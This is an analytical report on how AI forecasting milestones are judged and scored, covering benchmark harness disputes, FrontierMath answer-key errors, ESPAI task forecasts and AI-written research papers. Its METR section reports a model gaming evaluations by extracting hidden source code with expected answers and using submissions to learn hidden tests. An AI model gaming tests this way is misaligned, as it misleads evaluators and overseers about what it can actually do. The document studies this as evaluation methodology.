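A machine's score on a benchmark doesn't depend on a vote, but someone still has to decide which score counts, as three cases from 2026 show.

#### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is part of the series of tests that began with Chollet's visual puzzles. An AI model plays unfamiliar games without instructions, and its score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

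The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what it can remember. In the Standard harness, used for every company's models, Astra keeps only the notes it selects. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and it condenses long histories instead of losing them. The harness mattered more than how much the model reasoned. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best Standard score.

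OpenAI had disputed the official harness before Astra's release. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI's researchers argue that these settings match how people use the model. ARC Prize defends its Standard harness as the fairest way to compare companies and thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with it. It now publishes both kinds of score.

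Both positions are reasonable, because each score suits a different purpose. The 99.9% is more relevant to a milestone like ESPAI's, which depends on what a leading lab could achieve, since a lab can use whatever harness works best. The Standard scores are better for measuring progress from one model to the next. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lower score came from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

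#### Three ways to count cheating

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates their "time horizon". A 50% time horizon of two hours means a model succeeds about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to find out about hidden tests.

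| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If the milestone had been a time horizon of 50 hours, the model would have missed it under the first method and passed it under the other two. The choice of method also changes the model's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, two models from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, whereas 270 hours would be far above both.

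Counting cheating as failure seems right for a test of whether the model did the task. But a model that cheated might have been able to succeed honestly, so this method can understate its ability. Leaving the attempts out avoids assuming that the model would have failed, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones.

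Under their agreement, OpenAI had to approve METR's evaluation before it was published. METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result, but also that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A rule that names METR as the judge therefore has to allow for the possibility that a developer will keep results private.

LEAP panelists have also forecast METR's time horizons, but at an 80% success rate instead of 50%. Whether their forecasts are judged correct could therefore depend on how METR treats cheating. METR also added a new model to its results three days before the survey closed, so late respondents could have known a result that earlier ones didn't.

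#### Errors in the answer key

FrontierMath, the benchmark in the Metaculus question, has definite answers that a computer can check. In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI finished checking the following month, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

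Some errors can make a high score impossible. If a third of the problems had no correct answer that the computer would accept, a perfect mathematician would score only about 67%. In 2025 the median LEAP expert forecast that AI would reach 75% by 2030, and Murphy and colleagues defined "saturation" as at least 90% on the first three of the benchmark's four difficulty tiers. Both scores might have been impossible on the original problems. A forecaster who suspected this should have given a lower number, even if they expected rapid progress in mathematics.

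(Murphy and colleagues also report that 23% of experts expected saturation by 2030. This is the share of experts whose own median forecast was at least 90%, so it is neither a probability nor related to the 23% in the scenario question.)

The corrected version makes high scores more meaningful, but changes the test after people have made their forecasts. Using the original would keep the question the same, but also keep the test's mistakes. The Metaculus question had closed more than a year earlier, so even if new marking had raised a model's score above 40%, the recorded outcome would presumably have remained "No".

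On FrontierMath, the model must also submit an answer before it has used a million tokens (small pieces of text), and each program it runs can take at most 30 seconds. A model that needs more tokens or time could fail the test but still solve the same problem for a mathematician willing to wait. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, so the milestone's definition should also specify whether scores on those problems count.

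### What a usable rule must contain

A resolution rule has to settle these matters before anyone answers. ESPAI's description of its laundry task, for example, leaves several of them open. The figures in this possible rule are only illustrative.

| What the rule must settle | Possible wording for the laundry task |
|---|---|
| The test and the pass mark | Fold ten mixed heaps of 50 garments from a published list. At least nine must be as neat as the work of the median clothing-shop employee and finished as quickly. |
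| Permitted equipment and help | Any machine may take part, but nobody may touch it or the clothes after the start. |
| The judge | A named testing institute times the machine, and three shop managers grade the piles without knowing who folded them. |
| Cheating and faulty trials | A heap with hidden or damaged garments fails. The institute repeats a trial if its own equipment breaks down. |
| Changes to the test | The original garment list applies even if the institute later publishes a new one. |
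| The deadline | The institute must announce a pass by 31 December 2032. If no machine has passed by then, including because none entered, the answer is "No". |
| The number respondents give | The probability that the institute will announce a pass by the deadline. |

This rule would allow a clear verdict, but it would change ESPAI's question, because someone has to build the robot and enter it in the test. Respondents should therefore give a somewhat lower probability than they would give for the robot being feasible by the same date. A prize for the first machine to pass would reduce the difference by giving laboratories a reason to enter.

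The rule is also much longer than ESPAI's one-line description, and LEAP's scenario question shows how a long text can make it hard to see what respondents have to estimate. It would help to state which number they should estimate in the first sentence and again beside the answer box. AI Impacts could also give the full rule to a random half of respondents and its short question to the rest, which would show how much the judging arrangements change the forecast.

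## How task forecasts were revised and how they turned out

Between the 2022 and 2023 waves of ESPAI, the 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier, but the dates for the 32 single tasks in both waves moved only one year earlier on average. Grace and colleagues found earlier dates for 21 of these tasks and later dates for 11.

Some of this contrast comes from measuring the changes in years rather than as percentages. In the 2023 survey, half of the repeated tasks had forecast dates of 2028 or sooner, so the typical wait was about five years. In 2022 it was about seven, because the dates were a year later and the survey a year earlier. The typical wait fell by nearly 30%, compared with about 35% for both HLMI (37 years to 24) and FAOL (142 to 93). Respondents seem to have shortened all their forecasts by a similar proportion, which takes more years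 off the longer ones.

Among respondents who answered in years, Grace and colleagues found that the expected wait was clearly shorter in 2023 for seven of the tasks. It fell by 6.1 years for a bestselling novel or story, 5.0 for good answers to questions with no definite answer, 3.5 for the robot race, 2.7 each for transcribing speech and translating it from subtitled films, 2.3 for open-ended factual questions, and 1.9 for video from a new angle.

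About 15 months passed between the surveys, so the waits should have shrunk by more than a year even if nobody had changed their mind. One or two of the seven clear results may also be due to chance. Still, five of the seven tasks involve language or speech, which fits the release of ChatGPT between the surveys. The largest increase was 3.5 years, for working out the physical laws of a virtual world, although the confidence interval just includes no change.

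### Why most dates slipped after 2016

Grace and colleagues report that 15 of 18 tasks from the first wave, in 2016, had later forecast dates in the 2022 and 2023 waves, and three had earlier ones. The comparison leaves out the other 14 tasks from 2016. The forecast date for HLMI did not move later.

Some of the slippage may arise because ESPAI accepts only future dates, so a task whose predicted date has passed can only get a later one. The dates predicted in 2016 for laundry, poker, Angry Birds, factoid questions and the 20-minute Atari task all fell before October 2023. A later date for such a task doesn't show that respondents had become more pessimistic.

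Respondents may also read the same task description more strictly once machines come close to doing the task. No ESPAI wave has tested this. It probably isn't the main explanation. Stricter reading should have the most effect on the tasks chatbots do best, yet simple Python code and the school essay had the two earliest forecast dates in the 2023 survey.

For some tasks, respondents had learned that progress was slow. In 2016 the aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance that a robot could fold laundry as well as shop staff by 2022. No robot could do this by 2023, so it made sense to forecast a later date.

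The slippage was also uneven. When Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers in 2019, most of the milestones they compared had earlier forecast dates than in 2016. Any explanation based on standards rising every year has to account for this. Small samples probably explain some of the movement in both directions, but chance alone would rarely shift 15 of 18 tasks the same way.

### Revisions since 2023

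In the 2024 wave, the forecast date for HLMI moved to 2042 and the date for FAOL to 2098, which shortened the wait for HLMI by a quarter and the wait for FAOL by a fifth. Based on the figures in Portfolio, the wait for HLMI has shrunk by more than three years for every year that has passed since 2016.

Forecasters who use all the available evidence shouldn't be able to guess the direction of their next revision, since they would already have made it. The forecast date for HLMI has moved earlier in every wave, which suggests that researchers have been slow to react to progress. But there have been only three revisions, and different people answered each time.

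The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, can survey the same people more than once. In 2025 and again nine months later, 264 experts and superforecasters estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Although the averages changed little, 15% of participants raised their estimate by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one level. ESPAI can't detect such opposing changes because it doesn't track individuals.

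In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts much more sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all predict that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep only its AI systems as researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. Before the update, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029. In ESPAI's 2023 wave, the 50% date for automating the job of AI researcher was after 2053.

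Lifland and colleagues changed their dates because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and that the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. The new dates therefore depend heavily on an estimate that outsiders can't check. Lifland and colleagues say that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusion.

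### Where ten milestones stand

ESPAI has no designated judge of whether AI can do a task, so the last column of this table is this report's judgment, based on the evidence described below the table. Each forecast is the date by which respondents thought there was a 50% chance that AI could do the task. Many of the 2023 entries give only a limit on that date, not the date itself.

| Task | 2016 forecast | 2023 forecast | Status in late 2026 |
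|---|---|---|---|
| Translate text as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | 2028 or sooner | Met |
| Write a good school history essay | 2026 | 2028 or sooner | Met |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | 2028 or sooner | Met |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2050 | 2033 or sooner | Met |
| Build a website that takes payments | Not asked | 2028 or sooner | Met, on indirect evidence |
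| Outrun the fastest humans over 5 km on two legs | 2028 | 2033 or sooner | Met, on indirect evidence |
| Compose a US Top 40 song | 2027 | Before 2030 | Disputed |
| Run a machine-learning study and write the paper | Not asked | 2042 | Disputed |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | Not asked | 2050 | Disputed |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2022 | 2033 or sooner | Unmet |

#### Language and code

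The machine translation field's annual evaluation provides good evidence on translation. Kocmi and colleagues describe the 2024 edition in *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. Professional annotators marked the errors in translations for 11 language pairs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, was among the best systems for nine of those pairs. The evaluation also included professional translations, which are a higher standard than the one ESPAI uses, a bilingual person with no training in translation.

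In *A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays* (Herbold et al., 2023), teachers graded essays on 90 topics and gave ChatGPT's essays higher marks than pupils' essays. The comparison may overstate ChatGPT's ability, because the topics called for argument more than history and the pupils came from a website for people practising their English. Someone who thinks the essay must also get past software that detects machine-written text could still dispute that the milestone was met.

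Writing simple Python code is the clearest case. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4 a score of 67% on a standard set of short programming problems, many of them harder than quicksort.

The evidence for the payment website is less direct. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that AI systems wrote more than 80% of its approved code by May 2026. Building a small website to a specification is a modest job by comparison. But Anthropic's engineers still direct much of the AI systems' coding work, whereas ESPAI's task allows no further human input.

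#### The Putnam and the pop song

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) that its model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam problems, compared with 90 for the best human entrant. The problems had been public for almost a year, so some of the solutions may have been in the training data. Even so, the 2016 forecast of 2050 was about 25 years too late.

Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reports that the 2023 survey's forecast for an AI-generated Top 40 song was before 2030. In November 2025, an AI-generated song, "Walk My Walk", topped Billboard's chart of country music downloads. Relatively few people now buy downloads, so a song can top that chart with a few thousand sales, which is much easier than entering the national Top 40. However, the task requires only a song "good enough" to reach the Top 40, so a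 song could qualify without charting.

#### Robots

Reuters reported that a two-legged robot built by Honor, a Chinese phone maker, won a half-marathon for robots in Beijing in April 2026 in 50 minutes and 26 seconds. At that pace, 5 km takes just under 12 minutes, while the fastest men need nearly 13. The robot did not race them over 5 km, the distance in the survey, but ESPAI requires only that a leading lab could build a robot capable of beating them within a year.

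Progress on the laundry task has been much slower. In *π0* (2024), the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot taking clothes from a dryer and folding them, but much more slowly than a shop employee would. Under the feasibility rule, calling the task "unmet" means only that nobody has publicly shown a robot that meets the description.

### AI-written research papers

In 2023, the aggregate forecast was that AI would take 19 years to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference could accept, but a few AI-written papers had passed peer review by 2025.

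*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes papers from two AI systems. AI Scientist-v2 produced three manuscripts for a workshop at ICLR, a leading AI conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the system's developers withdrew it, as agreed in advance. Zochi had a paper accepted at ACL, a leading conference on language processing, though people helped to prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

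A single acceptance is weak evidence, because peer review at AI conferences is so noisy. In 2014 and 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed on a second try. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each paper had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one acceptance in 20 attempts would be

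1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Kirgis and colleagues therefore used a different test. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 and gave each to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given unfamiliar data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, additional computing power for experiments, and web access. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

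The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, the lack of original results and the dense writing. One reviewer said the agent had tried a few signals that failed and then concluded that no such signal could work. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

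The agents started with hypotheses similar to those of the original authors, but abandoned them after quick tests on small datasets. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Their automated reviewers repeatedly identified serious problems, some of which the human reviewers later raised too. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and both finished with more than half of their model credit unspent.

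The agents did much better at the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken computing environments and produced complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues had to fix one software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

The reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher. They were also coauthors of the study. But the agents' own automated reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, did not recommend acceptance in any round either. It had no good paper to judge, though, so it might have rejected anything. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent failed in similar ways.

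Whether AI has reached the milestone depends on how we read "could be accepted". If one success among an unknown number of attempts is enough, AI has probably reached it, setting aside the human help. If AI has to produce an acceptable paper on most questions, the two rejections are evidence that agents couldn't do so in mid-2026. But two questions are a small sample, and the study tested general-purpose agents. A system that a laboratory built over a year for this one task might do better, and it would count under ESPAI's rule.

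### The Navier–Stokes claim

In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, obtained with a model it had not released. These equations describe how fluids move and are the subject of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The problem is to prove either that a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or that it can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed at some point.

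A claim by the company that built the model still needs independent verification, which can take years. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of another Millennium problem, the Poincaré conjecture, in 2002 and 2003, and experts took until about 2006 to confirm that it was complete. The Clay Institute also won't consider a prize until the proof has been published, two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it.

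A formal proof that a computer could check would shorten the process, but mathematicians would still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original problem. A small difference in the assumptions about the starting flow or the forces acting on it could turn the problem into a much easier one.

ESPAI's task requires the machine to solve the problem "without more input from humans", whether or not the solution wins a prize. A correct proof could therefore fail to meet the milestone if mathematicians had suggested the approach or supplied a missing step. The label "disputed" is appropriate until people outside OpenAI confirm both the proof and how the model arrived at it.

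If the claim holds up on both points, the milestone came 24 years before its 2050 forecast date. This task had the latest date on the list, but it would have been achieved before robots could fold clothes as fast as shop staff.

### Forecasts that people have scored

Patrick Levermore scored the 2016 task forecasts in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023). He decided which tasks AI had publicly achieved by early 2023 and compared the results with the median forecasts, using the Brier score:

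B = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n

Here p is the forecast probability of a task and o is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The researchers scored 0.21. By Levermore's count, they had expected AI to achieve nine tasks by then, and it had achieved ten. He also found that their score would have been worse if they had expected every task to take one and a half times as long (0.26) or to arrive one and a half times as fast (0.29). As a group, then, the forecasts were not clearly too early or too late.

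They were less successful at predicting which tasks would be achieved first. Ten of the 32 tasks were achieved, and someone who gave every task the same 31% chance would also have scored about 0.21. This is a demanding comparison, because nobody could have known that share in 2016. Levermore's judgments on individual tasks were partly subjective, and he could count only achievements that laboratories had made public.

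#### Benchmarks

Forecasts of benchmark scores leave less room for such judgments. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, arranged for forecasters on the website Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. His *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) compares their predictions for June 2022 with the results.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
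| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters did not expect a score of about 50% on MATH until 2025. Their errors on the other benchmarks were much smaller, and progress on altered images was slower than they predicted.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar pattern when it scored its 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters and experts predicted many developments related to risks to humanity. Its report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), gives the average probability each group assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

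| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Result on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Result on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had expected AI to reach that level in 2035, and the experts in 2030. The experts' forecasts were more accurate on all four questions, but both groups gave each outcome less than a 50% chance.

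#### Time horizons

LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon looked too low within weeks. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best model could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. For the longest such horizon by the end of the year, the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's median and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months left for the record to rise.

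The experts' longer-range forecast is hard to reconcile with their short-range one. They forecast growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December, which implies a doubling about every seven months. At that rate the horizon would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert gave 2030. The superforecasters' date of 2028 is closer to the trend. Experts may have expected a sharp slowdown after 2026, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing them.

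The survey behind AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected predictions from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Like LEAP's survey, it was still open when an important new result appeared, in this case with OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model.

#### Predictions about the research agents

Before starting their experiments on existing models, Kirgis and colleagues also asked 12 of their collaborators, who work on AI research, evaluation and policy, to predict the results. Their median estimate of the chance of a weak acceptance or better was 30%, and nearly everyone correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts. But nine of the 11 who answered the question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve, which did not happen.

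### Which way the errors run

When forecasts about mathematics were wrong, they mostly underestimated progress. Forecasters expected the Putnam result, the olympiad gold medal and high MATH scores much later than they came. The evidence on software also suggests underestimation, but there is less of it and it covers shorter periods. Researchers in 2016 were roughly right about simple Python code, but more recent forecasts underestimated time horizons and how well agents would do at engineering.

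Among the physical tasks, the forecast for laundry was too early by at least four years, while the forecast for the robot race was probably too late by about two years. This may be because a running robot repeats one movement that engineers can measure and improve, whereas every heap of clothes is different. Two tasks are too few to establish a rule, but they are a reason not to treat "robotics" as a single forecast.

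A forecast that machines will win the Putnam in 2050 could be proved wrong by 2026 only if a machine had already succeeded. Counting all the errors visible so far therefore overstates how often forecasts were too late. A fairer test uses only the tasks whose forecast dates have arrived. In the table of milestones, machines could translate, write the essay and write Python code by the dates forecast in 2016, but could not do laundry by its forecast date.

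The choice of benchmarks may add to the impression that forecasters are too cautious. Organisers of forecasting contests tend to choose tests that many laboratories are trying to beat, because nobody would learn much from a test that everyone ignores. Progress is likely to be faster on such tests than on ordinary work, so forecasters who underestimate benchmark scores may still predict progress there correctly, or even overestimate it.

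### From short-range accuracy to long-range dates

The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the early questions in its 2022 tournament and their estimates of long-run risks. The scores so far therefore give no reason to favour either the optimists or the pessimists. People who forecast well over a few years may still have better views about the distant future, and if they do, we could give their long-range dates more weight.

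Many of the short-range results also have the same cause, the progress of large language models, but HLMI depends partly on tasks for which these models may be little help. Laundry is one of the few such tasks in the table, and researchers' forecast for it was wrong in the opposite direction.

In 2016 researchers predicted that the Putnam task would take AI 34 years, and it took a little over nine, or 28% of the forecast. They predicted 5.6 years for laundry, which AI still hasn't achieved after more than ten, at least 1.8 times the forecast. If the 2024 forecasts are off by similar proportions, the predicted 18-year wait for HLMI could turn out to be 5 years or more than 32, and the predicted 74-year wait for FAOL could be 21 years or more than 130.
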